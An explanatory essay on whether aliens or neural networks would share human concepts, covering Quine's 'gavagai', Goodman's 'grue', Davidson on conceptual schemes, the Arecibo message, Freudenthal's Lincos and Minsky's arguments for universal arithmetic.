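# Which human concepts should we expect a nonhuman intelligence to share?

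## What does it mean for a human and a nonhuman mind to share a concept?

Philosophers have long wondered whether a mind very different from ours would share our concepts. Whyte's *Mathematical SETIbacks* traces the interest back at least to the young Immanuel Kant. The question became practical in the twentieth century, when radio telescopes made it possible to send messages to other stars and the people composing them had to decide what a recipient would already understand. Arithmetic seemed the most likely candidate, followed by physics, and morality seemed the least likely. People now ask the same question about neural networks, the sort of program behind today's artificial intelligence, whose inner workings researchers can record and compare. In particular, they ask whether a machine can come to share human values or only human mathematics and physics. For both aliens and machines, the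 answer depends largely on what counts as sharing a concept.

### Agreeing on every case so far

A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind uses to recognise, predict or reason about them. Its extension is the set of things it applies to. The concept *poison* groups substances by the harm they do to a living body, and its extension includes arsenic, cyanide and hemlock juice. An obvious test of whether two minds share a concept is whether they sort things the same way.

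However, two concepts can apply to exactly the same things and still differ. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) gives the example of a five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. Every Indian nickel is a buffalo nickel, and vice versa. A novice who sees a doctored coin, with the Indian's head on the front and something else on the back, may conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert would call the coin a fake. The two concepts were separate for the novice all along, though no genuine coin would ever have revealed it.

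A worse difficulty is that nobody ever sees a whole extension. Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with the invented word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future moment *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. (No emerald has to change colour for this.) Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. A mind that thinks in terms of green and a mind that thinks in terms of grue agree about every emerald they see before *t*, but the first expects the first emerald dug up after *t* to be green, while the second expects it to be blue.

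The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green doesn't. The argument uses a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and examined before *t*, or green and not so examined. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention the date. The two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, so nothing in their grammar or meaning marks either as the right one for making predictions. Goodman concluded that we rely on green because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. That is a fair description of human habit, but it gives no reason to expect the same habit in a creature with a different past.

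Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "Rabbit". To test this, the linguist works out which words probably mean "yes" and "no", then asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and records whether the speaker assents or dissents. Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit". The word might still apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit, or to the whole scattered mass of rabbit in the world. Pointing can't rule these out, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that one?" would help if the linguist knew which local expressions meant "same" and "one". But those need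 translating too, and the linguist can always translate them to fit whichever reading of "gavagai" came first.

Goodman's two minds diverge at *t*, while Quine's two speakers never do, however long anyone watches them. This makes Quine's puzzle deeper but less pressing, because if another creature reacts to every rabbit as we do, we can get along with it for most purposes. Grue is the practical worry, since a mind's groupings could match ours on everything we have thought to check and differ on the next case.

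Quine did think that translators could identify some logical words from assent and dissent alone. A word means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns one that people accept into one they reject, and vice versa. A word means "and" if people accept a compound sentence made with it exactly when they accept both halves. He also attributed reports of peoples who believe contradictions to bad translation, since better translation "imposes our logic upon them". So we have more reason to expect shared logic than a shared concept of a rabbit, although some of the agreement comes from the translator's own policy.

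### Three grades of sharing

Even where the groupings match, people who say that another mind shares a concept may be claiming quite different things. Take *poison* again.

The weakest claim is that the other mind could learn the concept. An intelligent being that lives on sunlight and never eats may never have had a reason to classify substances as poisonous. If someone explained digestion and death to it and gave it some examples, it might soon identify poisons as well as a pharmacist does. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, offers a human parallel in which a person who has never seen snow may be unable to think of snow falling, but may become able to after being shown some.

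Even this claim could be false of some pairs of minds. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that a person with a permanent mental age of nine can never understand some things that other adults can, and suggested that there might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours in the same way. Edward, who examines Nagel's views, adds that the obstacle need not be a missing concept. A child who plays chess has the concepts of king, move and checkmate, but may still never be able to understand why a player had a guaranteed win in four moves.

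A stronger claim is that the other mind already uses the concept before anyone explains it. An alien species that eats will probably have learned to tell harmful food from safe food, and its doctors may have a word for the harmful kind. Their list of poisons may differ from ours, because whether a substance is poisonous depends on whose body takes it in (chocolate can kill a dog). The aliens would still share our concept of a substance that harms whoever takes it in, even if they had never thought about what is poisonous to humans.

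The strongest claim is that the other mind cares about what the concept refers to. A toxicologist and a murderer can have the same concept of poison, down to the lethal dose, though one uses it to protect people and the other to kill them. An alien or a machine might know exactly which substances kill humans and have no desire to do either. People easily confuse knowing with caring when the concept is *cruelty* or *fairness*, though they rarely do with *poison*. Even if a system has learned such concepts, we need separate evidence to tell whether it acts on them.

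### Why two minds might have the same concept

If another mind already uses one of our concepts, one possible explanation is that the world is divided up in a way any observant mind would notice. Goodman doubted this. He held that people make the structure they claim to find, and his favourite example was the Big Dipper, which is a figure in the sky only because somebody picked out those stars and named them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Hilary Putnam replied that this is somewhat plausible for the Big Dipper but not at all for the stars in it. We partly decide where to draw the boundary of "star", but we don't decide whether there is anything for the word to apply to. Putnam's view seems more plausible. Astronomers elsewhere in the galaxy may well have a concept of star, but they are very unlikely to have the Big Dipper, because those stars wouldn't look like a dipper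 from most other places.

Two minds might also come to share a concept because each looks for the shortest description that fits its observations. But the length of a description depends on the concepts a mind starts with. Green is simple to state for a mind that starts with green, and complicated for one that starts with grue (green if first observed before a certain date, and blue otherwise). Simplicity can therefore produce agreement only between minds that started with similar concepts. A creature with eyes like ours can probably just see that a thing is green, but would have to check the date to know that it is grue. If such creatures all settle on green for that reason, they agree because their eyes are similar.

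A more down-to-earth explanation is that minds share concepts because they have similar needs. Anything that eats benefits from recognising poison. Creatures that cooperate over long periods might find promises useful, while solitary ones might not. Whyte applies this reasoning to aliens who could pick up a radio message. They would face the same physical limits on radio as we do, and it is hard to see how they could have built a radio telescope without some mathematics. This doesn't settle how much mathematics they would need or how closely it would resemble ours.

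The remaining explanation is transmission, in which one mind acquires a concept from another mind's words, records or labels. Children learn what a promise is largely this way. As far as anyone knows, humans and aliens have never communicated, and alien life would have a history wholly separate from ours. (Some scientists have proposed that life on Earth came from space, which would make us distant relatives of life elsewhere, but Whyte notes that the evolutionary gap would still be far wider than the one between a human and a lion.) An alien with the concept of poison would therefore be a case of independent convergence, meaning that two minds reached the same concept without either learning it from the other.

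Language models, the AI systems that produce text, are at the other extreme. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how developers train these systems on internet-scale data, with tasks such as predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of that data is human writing, which is full of human concepts. A model that has processed millions of passages about antidotes and broken promises has had ample opportunity to learn *poison* and *promise*. That makes a language model much more likely than an alien to have our concepts, especially parochial ones like the Big Dipper. It also makes language models weak evidence about minds in general. When one of them uses *promise* correctly, we learn little about whether a mind that had never encountered humans would have a similar concept.

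### Could another mind's concepts be wholly closed to us?

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues that it makes no sense to suppose that some minds have concepts so foreign that none of them match ours.

A conceptual scheme is usually pictured as a whole system of concepts through which a mind views the world. Davidson proposed that languages express the same scheme if people can translate one into the other. A wholly different scheme would then belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part. We would need a reason to call it a language, and Davidson rejected two suggested reasons. The first is that it organises the world in its own way. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and to compare two arrangements we need shoes and shirts that both parties recognise. The second is that it fits its speakers' experience. For Davidson,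 a theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply a true theory, so the foreign scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable". He thought that we can't understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. We can say that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but to say the same sort of thing about a foreign sentence, we have to put our own translation of it after the "if and only if".

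Approaching the foreign language through an intermediate one doesn't help either. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

All this rests on an account of how anyone understands anyone else. If a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted boats), your friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word oddly. You can choose sensibly between these explanations only because you assume your friend is right about nearly everything else. An interpreter of a stranger's language has to assume broad agreement from the start, because otherwise there is no way to work out what the speakers mean or believe. Ernie Lepore's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)*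 (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, highlights the role of causes. The interpreter looks for something in the surroundings that prompts both the speaker's remark and the interpreter's own response, and takes the remark to be about that.

The standard reply is that translation can fail for some words and succeed for the rest. Davidson himself accepted that one language may have a word for which another has no equivalent, and that we can make sense of such gaps when they are "local enough". He denied that they show a difference of scheme, because nothing forces us to say that the speakers have different concepts instead of different beliefs. (He was just as unwilling to say that all speakers share one scheme.)

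Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, argued that some terms of one scientific theory can't be translated into the language of a rival. He followed the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that rival theories can share most of their vocabulary but differ in a small group of terms that define one another. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, spoke of "dephlogisticated air". No expression in the chemistry of oxygen translates the phrase, though the chemists who used it were sometimes referring to oxygen. Sankey also argued that understanding does not require translation. A child learns a first language with no earlier one to translate into, and a bilingual person may understand a word that has no equivalent in their other language.

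If Sankey is right, we may still be able to learn a concept that we cannot translate, as the sunlight-eater could learn *poison*. Nagel's worry is harder to answer. There may be concepts that we could neither translate nor learn, and an argument about what we could recognise does not rule them out. Nagel accused Davidson of confining reality to what humans can think, and Edward defends Davidson against this charge. Either way, any creature that we could recognise as talking would have to agree with us about a great deal, but Davidson's argument does not settle whether that agreement would extend to prime numbers, atoms or promises.

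### Looking inside a neural network

Quine's linguist can only observe behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, combines the results and passes a number on. Training finds good weights without anyone writing in the network's concepts by hand. The weights usually start out random. A training program measures how far the network's output on some examples is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

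When a network processes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, its units take on values. The pattern of these values, usually a list of numbers, is the network's representation of the input. Landau and Keren explain that in a network that recognises images, early layers may come to respond to edges, and later layers to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene. Inputs that the network treats as alike tend to get similar lists, which lets researchers compare one network with another.

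Researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a representation, to find out whether the representation carries information about that property. To look for *poison* in a language model, they might feed in the names of a thousand substances, record the list of numbers each name produces, and train the probe on half of these lists to separate poisonous substances from harmless ones. If the probe then sorts the other half correctly, the representations carry information about which substances are poisonous. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, let alone that it will act to keep poison away from people.

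Landau and Keren illustrate a problem like the rabbit problem with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. We can say that the state stands for dogs and the system sometimes makes mistakes, or that it stands for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and the system is always right. A record of what triggers the state fits both descriptions. For the same reason, they argue, finding that two networks have similar representations does not establish what either network represents. They recommend looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If the state makes a household robot fetch dog biscuits, there is more reason to say it stands for dogs.

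## What did the designers of messages to aliens assume the recipient would know?

Someone who sends a radio message to another star can't point at things, see how the recipient reacts or correct a mistake, and a reply might take thousands of years. The sender has to guess what the recipient already knows and build the message on that guess. These guesses are easiest to see in the Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers broadcast in 1974, and in Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960.

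### The Arecibo message

In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent a message of 1,679 ones and zeros into space, using one radio frequency for the ones and another for the zeros. A recipient first has to notice that the signal is artificial and count the digits correctly. Then, as Whyte describes the plan, it has to see something unusual in the total. The number 1,679 is 23 times 73, and both of these are prime, so there are only two ways to arrange the digits in a rectangle with several rows and several columns, compared with 38 ways for 1,680 digits.

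Arranged in 23 rows of 73, the characters form a pattern that doesn't look random but makes no sense. The designers hoped that a recipient who got this far would try 73 rows of 23, which gives a picture. The observatory's staff wrote in 1975 that the primes would help any recipient find the right format. But a recipient could manage without the concept of a prime by trying rows of two characters, then three, and so on up to 23. The primes are a hint that the total is worth looking into, but only for a recipient who finds primes remarkable.

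The designers also assumed that the recipient would think of making a picture. It has to arrange the characters in rows of 23, one below another, and treat the two kinds of character as dark and light squares. This would come naturally to a creature that sees and draws, but one that relied on hearing might look for a tune instead.

The top of the picture shows the numbers from 1 to 10 in binary, which uses only ones and zeros. Below them are 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus. The designers used these elements to describe the parts of DNA. The sugar in DNA appears as 7, 5, 0, 1, 0, which stands for seven hydrogen atoms, five carbon, no nitrogen, one oxygen and no phosphorus. A recipient has to recognise the five atomic numbers as elements, and then guess that later groups of five numbers count atoms of those elements in the same order.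 Further down are a double helix, a human figure, the Sun with its planets and a radio telescope. The Earth is set out of line with the other planets, nearer to the figure. Beside the figure is the number 14, which gives a person's height if the recipient thinks of multiplying it by the wavelength of the signal, 12.6 centimetres.

A chemist anywhere in the galaxy might identify the five elements without knowing anything about the Earth. But Whyte points out that the drawings of the human and the telescope would probably be recognizable only to someone who already knew how we draw them. The pictures of the parts of DNA show so little of their structure that they might mean nothing even to other humans.

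The format is also vulnerable to lost characters. If one goes missing, the recipient counts 1,678, which is 2 times 839, and will probably arrange the message in two very long rows. The astronomer Carl Sagan recognised this problem, which senders can solve by repeating the message. Noise that flips a character does little harm, because it changes the colour of only one square of the picture.

The Cosmic Call messages, sent from the Evpatoria observatory in Crimea in 1999 and 2003, relied less on primes. Each consisted of many pages of 16,129 characters, or 127 rows of 127. The designers, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, chose a product of primes largely because they liked the look of it, according to Whyte. They also included marks that recur at regular intervals, so that a recipient could find the length of a row by looking for repetition, though it would still have to think of arranging the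 characters into a picture.

### Lincos, a language that starts with sums

Other designers preferred a language to a picture. In 1952, the British scientist Lancelot Hogben sketched one called Astraglossa. According to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part I*, Hogben wanted the two sides to recognise each other through numbers and to talk first about astronomy.

Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht University, was more ambitious. In 1960 he published a book on Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*), a language in which he hoped people could eventually tell other worlds about anything, including human conduct. Lentink (2025) argues in *The Cosmic Language* that the book was also a contribution to mathematics education and formal linguistics. Latronico (2008) writes in *Communication Against Logical Form* that nobody has ever broadcast a message in Lincos.

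Freudenthal assumed that the recipients of his lessons would know the mathematics and have to learn the language. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) explains that this reverses the usual situation in a classroom, where children know the teacher's language and have to learn the mathematics.

His own summary, *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), begins with a flawed way to teach addition. Suppose we send four short pulses, an unfamiliar signal we can call POF, two pulses, another unfamiliar signal we can call RIK, and six pulses. We mean "4 plus 2 equals 6", but a recipient could equally well take POF to mean "equals" and RIK to mean "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums of the same kind won't help, because whenever *a* + *b* = *c* is true, *a* = *c* − *b* is true as well. Quine's linguist had the same problem in deciding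 whether a word meant "rabbit" or "stage of a rabbit".

Freudenthal solves this problem by starting with sentences that contain only one unknown word. He first sends four pulses, RIK, and four pulses, then does the same with other pairs of equal numbers. The recipient should conclude that RIK means "equals" rather than "minus", because "4 minus 4" isn't a complete statement. POF is then the only unknown word in 4 POF 2 RIK 6, and it has to mean "plus".

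Even so, the examples don't quite prove that RIK means "equals". It could mean "is no greater than", since 4 is no greater than 4. A recipient would reject this reading because a sender who meant it would surely have included 3 RIK 4 as well. That inference is sensible, but it concerns the sender's intentions, not arithmetic. Latronico also points out that if all the examples of "equals" use numbers from 1 to 5, nothing in them strictly permits the recipient to use the word with 6. The recipient has to extend the pattern in the way the sender expects.

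Freudenthal teaches the rest of the mathematics the same way. He sends 3+7=7+3, 3+11=11+3 and so on, and then 3+*A*=*A*+3. The recipient should gather that *A* stands for any number. He introduces "implies" by sending pairs of formulas with the new word between them, where the second formula always follows from the first. He introduces "and so on" with fractions whose digits repeat without end.

The second chapter is about time. Freudenthal sends an unknown word, a long dash, "equals", another unknown word and a number, and then repeats the message with dashes of other lengths. The number is always proportional to the length of the dash, so the recipient can work out that the first word means "duration" and the second means "second". A clock then ticks in the background for the rest of the broadcast, so Freudenthal can date events.

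Pulses and dashes differ from every other word in Lincos because they are examples of what they mean. Three pulses are three of something, and a dash that stands for two seconds lasts for two seconds. Freudenthal thought that he could change most of his vocabulary at will but not these words. Shells and Pebbles connects the choice with his former mentor, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that we get the idea of number from noticing one moment give way to the next. On that view, a recipient doesn't need any definition of "three", only an experience of time that resembles ours. (Brouwer himself doubted that language could ever guarantee that a listener's thought matches the speaker's.)

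### Teaching "right" and "wrong" by radio

The third chapter, on human behaviour, is the longest and hardest. Freudenthal couldn't show people doing anything except talking, and they had nothing to talk about except mathematics. So he wrote short radio plays in which characters called Ha and Hi set each other sums. Ha asks Hi what 2+2 is, Hi answers 4, and Ha says "right". If the answer is poor, the response is "wrong". After many such scenes, the recipient should guess that Ha and Hi are beings who can speak, and that "right" and "wrong" express approval and disapproval.

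If "right" always followed a true answer, the recipient might think that it meant "true". To prevent this, the book includes a scene that *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (Bassi 1992) reproduces. One speaker asks for the number which gives 10 when multiplied by 4. The other answers 10/4, and the first says "bad". The second tries 1/4, which is also bad, and then 5/2, which is good. Since 10/4 and 5/2 are the same number, the first answer was true, but it was bad because the second speaker hadn't reduced the fraction to its lowest terms. Latronico discusses a scene that makes this distinction explicit. A speaker asked for 100+1 replies "100+1", and the questioner says that the answer is true but that giving it was bad.

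In later scenes speakers also use "bad" for answers that are hard to follow and for answers from someone who wasn't asked. Latronico asks what a false sum, an unreduced fraction and an interruption have in common. They all break the rules of conversation, which require people to be truthful, clear and relevant and not to answer questions meant for others. The philosopher Paul Grice described such rules some years after Lincos appeared. A recipient that already follows rules like these could see the connection at once, but otherwise the list of bad things would look arbitrary.

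This seems right, though a recipient might still learn to predict when Ha will say "bad" by treating the word as a name for whatever Ha rejects. It would then know something about the speakers' manners in arithmetic without sharing their disapproval, but it could not learn from scenes about fractions what they would think of torture.

To learn even a word like "know" from Freudenthal's message, the recipient has to assume that the speakers in it make sense. Davidson thought that every interpreter has to make some such assumption. Latronico shows that in the message's early scenes, a speaker knows something only after someone has told them. In a later scene, a speaker knows about a noise that nobody mentioned, and explains this with a new word intended to mean "perceive". A recipient who had taken the earlier scenes as a strict definition of "know" could conclude that the speaker was talking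 nonsense. Freudenthal needs it to revise its understanding of "know" instead.

Freudenthal then turns to wishing, permitting and forbidding. Two characters promise each other to do something, and a third says they are therefore "obliged" to do it. The characters call on a liar to speak the truth. A character is "allowed" to tell another "I want you to do this", but it is more "polite" to ask a question that begins "May I ask you".

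The recipient could misread each of these scenes. From the two requests, it might conclude that "polite" means "long-winded". It might take the third character's remark about the promise as a forecast, and so think "obliged" means "likely". Adding a short polite request would rule out "long-winded", and a scene in which someone breaks a promise and a bystander says "bad" would count against "likely". But the recipient learned "bad" from wrong answers to sums, so it may wonder whether breaking a promise is an offence or just a wrong prediction. If its own species has nothing like a promise, it is hard to see which further scene would settle the matter.

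Freudenthal's *Towards a Cosmic Language* explicitly assumes that recipients are "akin to humanity in their mental facilities and development", though not necessarily in their bodies. His book also assumes that the recipient must be "human or at least humanlike" in mental state and experience, according to Joseph Blum's *Book Review* for the US National Security Agency.

Some of the third chapter could be understood without this assumption. A recipient with arithmetic and a clock could work out who spoke to whom, in what order, and which remarks tended to follow which. It could also learn the rules of the games that Freudenthal stages towards the end. In one of them, two players take turns adding a number between one and ten to a running total, and whoever takes the total past a hundred wins. But the recipient couldn't learn from the rules why anyone would want to win, or why the loser pays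 a forfeit. It would have to draw on its own life to understand that, and to understand almost everything that makes "obliged" and "polite" moral or social words. Latronico concludes that Freudenthal was naming things the recipient had to understand already, rather than teaching concepts.

Later designers have wanted to say more about morality than Freudenthal did. Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist who worked at the SETI Institute, an American centre for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, proposed that messages should explain altruism, the willingness to make sacrifices to help others. A message might show that one being gave something up and another benefited, but it would be much harder to show that the first did so for the other's sake. Without that, the recipient might take the act for a trade or a mistake. Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, a chapter in a book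 on altruism that Vakoch edited, expects emotions and intentions to be especially hard to share across space, because understanding them requires knowing the other side's circumstances and history. Dunér thinks we can mainly hope for both sides to attend to the same thing.

The last chapter of Lincos, on mechanics, is easier than the one before it. Two characters, Ha and Hi, perceive the same event at different times, and Freudenthal uses the delay to introduce distance. He introduces mass by having a character find one of two equally large objects harder to carry. He can then state the speed of light, the wavelengths that hydrogen emits and Newton's law of gravitation, and the recipient can compare these with its own measurements to find out how long a metre is and how heavy a kilogram is.

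Freudenthal was wary of sending numbers from physics without context. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1970) had written to him about a suggestion to transmit the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and has the same value in any units. Freudenthal (1970) replied that another civilisation might define the constant with an extra factor of 2π and so fail to recognise ours. He preferred to describe hydrogen, because the context would make the meaning clear. A recipient that misunderstood "metre" would find that our figures didn't fit its own hydrogen, but it would have no comparable way to check its understanding of "obliged".

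### Why the designers trusted mathematics

Freudenthal started with mathematics partly because he couldn't show the recipient anything concrete. But he and most other designers also expected any recipient to know some mathematics. In 1971, at an international conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence, the historian William McNeill doubted that we could understand a signal from another civilisation. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that McNeill had overlooked mathematics, which Crick called a natural language that both sides would probably share and that was easy to encode for transmission. McNeill wasn't convinced, but most participants agreed with Crick, as Whyte relates.

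Crick's reply is more convincing about how to begin a message than about how to continue it. A beginning was most of what the Arecibo designers needed, since they were content to show that somebody lived here. McNeill's doubts apply more strongly to the third chapter of Lincos, which uses conversations about arithmetic to teach how people behave.

At the same conference, the Soviet astronomer Lev Gindilis gave a more specific reason for expecting common ground. He compared sender and recipient to players in a game who must guess each other's strategy, as the communications experts of hostile armies do, except that both want the guesses to succeed. They also share the space between their antennas, where gas, dust and planetary atmospheres affect radio waves in the same way whoever sends them. Engineers on both sides can therefore work out which wavelengths travel best and expect each other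 to choose them.

Jill Tarter, who led research at the SETI Institute for many years, wrote in 2001 that for the purposes of the search, intelligence is "the ability to build a transmitter", because that is what astronomers can detect. Message designers therefore don't need to show that every intelligent creature has mathematics, since only creatures with radio can receive the message, and they must have known enough to build the equipment.

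This is a good argument for expecting some mathematics, although Whyte mentions an exotic exception, a creature that perceives radio waves directly, as we see light. But the argument doesn't show that the recipient will understand a message. Dunér remarks that a satellite can receive and answer our signals without being intelligent. A recipient also has to realise that somebody meant something by the signal. Dunér thinks radio builders probably could, because advanced technology requires many individuals to cooperate, which requires complex communication and a system of rules such as ethics. If that is correct, radio engineering is evidence of social rules as well as geometry, but we still wouldn't know which rules, or whether they include anything like a promise.

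### Does every key need another key?

Even a recipient that knows all the right mathematics has to work out what to do with the message. In *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin (2001) considers a message in two parts. The first sets out a logical notation with terms for "planet", "star" and so on. The recipient is supposed to learn the terms by applying the notation to its own planetary system, then use them to read the second part, which describes ours. But it would have to know that the first part is a key to the second, and that it should compare the terms with its planets rather than, say, the parts of a helium atom. To know this, it would need a second key explaining the first, and then a third explaining the second.

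De Bruin adapted this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the meaning of a sentence can't be a picture, because a picture also needs interpreting. We understand sentences because we have learned how to use them. Whyte refers to a related argument by Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), who start instead from Quine's linguist. The linguist can ask "Gavagai?" and watch what happens, but the recipient of a broadcast can't ask anything. Their argument requires only that one message has several consistent translations and that the recipient has no way to choose between them. It doesn't depend on an endless series of keys.

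The designers argued that a recipient can understand some signs without a key. Three pulses can represent the number three because there are three of them, and a longer pause marks a stronger break between words than a short one. Freudenthal wrote that the recipient would grasp the use of pauses without an explanation, "if he understands anything at all". The designers then introduced each new word through many examples, alongside words the recipient already knew.

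The regress must stop somewhere, because children do learn a first language. They manage it because they respond to examples in much the same way as the adults around them. They also have help that Freudenthal's recipients lack. Bassi notes that people smile, frown and point at things while a child is learning, and that the child finds out when it has made a mistake. A recipient with only a broadcast to learn from has to share more of our natural responses from the start. It is fairly plausible that it would hear three pulses as three, but much less plausible that it would recognize a promise when two voices announce what they will do. De Bruin concluded that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence is really a search for extraterrestrial human beings. Freudenthal might have accepted that conclusion, since he had assumed humanlike minds from the beginning.

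In the same letter of 1970, Lederberg asked Freudenthal how anyone could prove that they had interpreted a lost language such as Etruscan correctly, when almost the only test is whether the interpretation contradicts itself. Freudenthal answered that surviving Etruscan and Mayan texts deal with unfamiliar religions and that their writers weren't trying to help us, whereas he had designed Lincos to be understood. He added that he had often given Lincos texts to people at conferences and they had always managed to decipher them, though he admitted that this wasn't a well-controlled experiment. All of his subjects were human, and most had presumably learned at school to reduce fractions such as 10/4 to 5/2.

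## Would any intelligence have our arithmetic?

Freudenthal assumed that anyone who received his lessons would already know some arithmetic. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, tried to explain why they would. Other writers think that arithmetic grew out of particular human activities, such as sharing food and measuring land, and that an intelligent creature that lived differently might never develop it.

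### Minsky's counting machines

Minsky argued that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so a creature that survives by solving hard problems has to keep track of what it has and what it is trying to achieve. To do so, it needs symbols for things, causes and goals. Evolution also tends to produce simple ideas before complicated ones. If a simple and useful idea has no close alternative, every evolving mind should eventually come across it, and Minsky thought arithmetic was such an idea. He admitted that his arguments were "very weak" and said he would pretend otherwise for brevity, but one of them rests on an experiment.

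The experiment used Turing machines, imaginary computers that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time, and a short table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it follows next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the possible machines, starting with those that had the smallest tables, and looked at what each one did. The number of machines grows so fast with the size of the table that they got through only the first few thousand.

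Some of the machines stopped. Many erased the tape, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. Minsky reports that the few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over. He called these A-machines and regarded them as the seeds of arithmetic. Machines that counted in a similar but different way, which he called B-machines, would have to be far more complicated. A mind that tried simple processes would therefore find many A-machines before finding any B-machine.

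Minsky drew from this what he called the sparseness principle, that when simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. This is because a short list of rules can have endless consequences, but there are very few short lists. There are only 1,024 strings of ten ones and zeros, but over a million strings of twenty. If each ten-digit string were a set of rules that produced one twenty-digit string, about 999 in every thousand twenty-digit strings would have no such rules behind them. So if we slightly alter the consequences of some simple rules, we will almost never get the consequences of other simple rules.

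Minsky invited readers to test this by inventing a number system that leaves out 4. We would count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once all the sums work, 5 plus 5 is 9 and 5 behaves exactly as 4 used to, so we have only changed the names. As a schoolboy, Minsky had also spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, but each attempt either gave absurd results, such as making 1 equal to 2, or turned out to have no signs at all.

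Minsky also considered treating 139 and 145 as the same number. In that case 6 has to equal 0, and 4 plus 5 is 3. He thought such systems were useless for keeping track of real things, but this goes too far, since a clock tells the time with one, treating 13 as 1. A shepherd couldn't count sheep that way, because a flock of thirteen would get the same number as a single sheep. Ordinary arithmetic may have no close rival for counting large flocks exactly, but a creature that never needed to do that might manage with "one, two, three, many."

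A more important limitation of the experiment is that every Turing machine writes separate marks in separate squares, so Minsky's machines had something to count from the start. He and Bobrow found that adding one more mark is among the simplest things to do with a row of marks. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a mind that never encountered separate things would think of counting.

### Several definitions of computation that turned out to agree

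An episode from the 1930s gives the sparseness principle some support. People had followed recipes for calculation, such as long division, for centuries, but nobody had defined exactly what such recipes could achieve. Then several mathematicians proposed definitions within a few years, as Hoare (2004) recounts in *1936*, an article on the history of logic.

At Princeton, Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene defined a class of calculations using a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, adapting a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used recursion, in which each value of a function depends on earlier values. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, for example, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Turing described his machines, and Emil Post, in New York, described a similar process that followed lists of very simple instructions.

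These definitions look nothing like each other, but they all cover exactly the same calculations. Most mathematicians now believe that this class includes everything a person could work out by following fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives a common version of the claim, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Gödel at first refused to accept either Church's definition or his own as a full account of calculation, but in 1946 he called it "a kind of miracle" that an exact account existed.

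The proposals were not all independent. Church and Kleene worked together, and in 1935 Church restated his claim in Gödel's terms. Turing's proposal is a better example of independence. He was a 23-year-old newcomer to logic in Cambridge who had learned about the problem from a lecture course the year before. He showed his lecturer a draft of his solution in April 1936, just as Church was submitting his own. Post knew about Church's claim in 1936 but not about Turing's machines. However, as Hoare explains, Post had already anticipated the main results of the 1930s in 1921, when there was hardly anyone in America to discuss them with. He didn't publish them at the time.

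So at least two people came to the same idea largely independently. But both knew the whole numbers and had studied the same tradition of formal logic, and Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pen and paper. Their agreement is good evidence that the question "What can we calculate by following rules?" has one natural answer. However, a highly intelligent creature might never ask that question, and so might not have the concept.

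### True everywhere but not used everywhere

Drawing on Wittgenstein, de Bruin argues that a statement can be true everywhere without being used everywhere. People conclude that arithmetic is universal because it is hard to imagine a planet where two pairs of fruit make five. But before we can talk to aliens about multiplication, they need to use it too. Wittgenstein told his students that nothing that happens will ever make us call a calculation false, but that we wouldn't use it if things were different.

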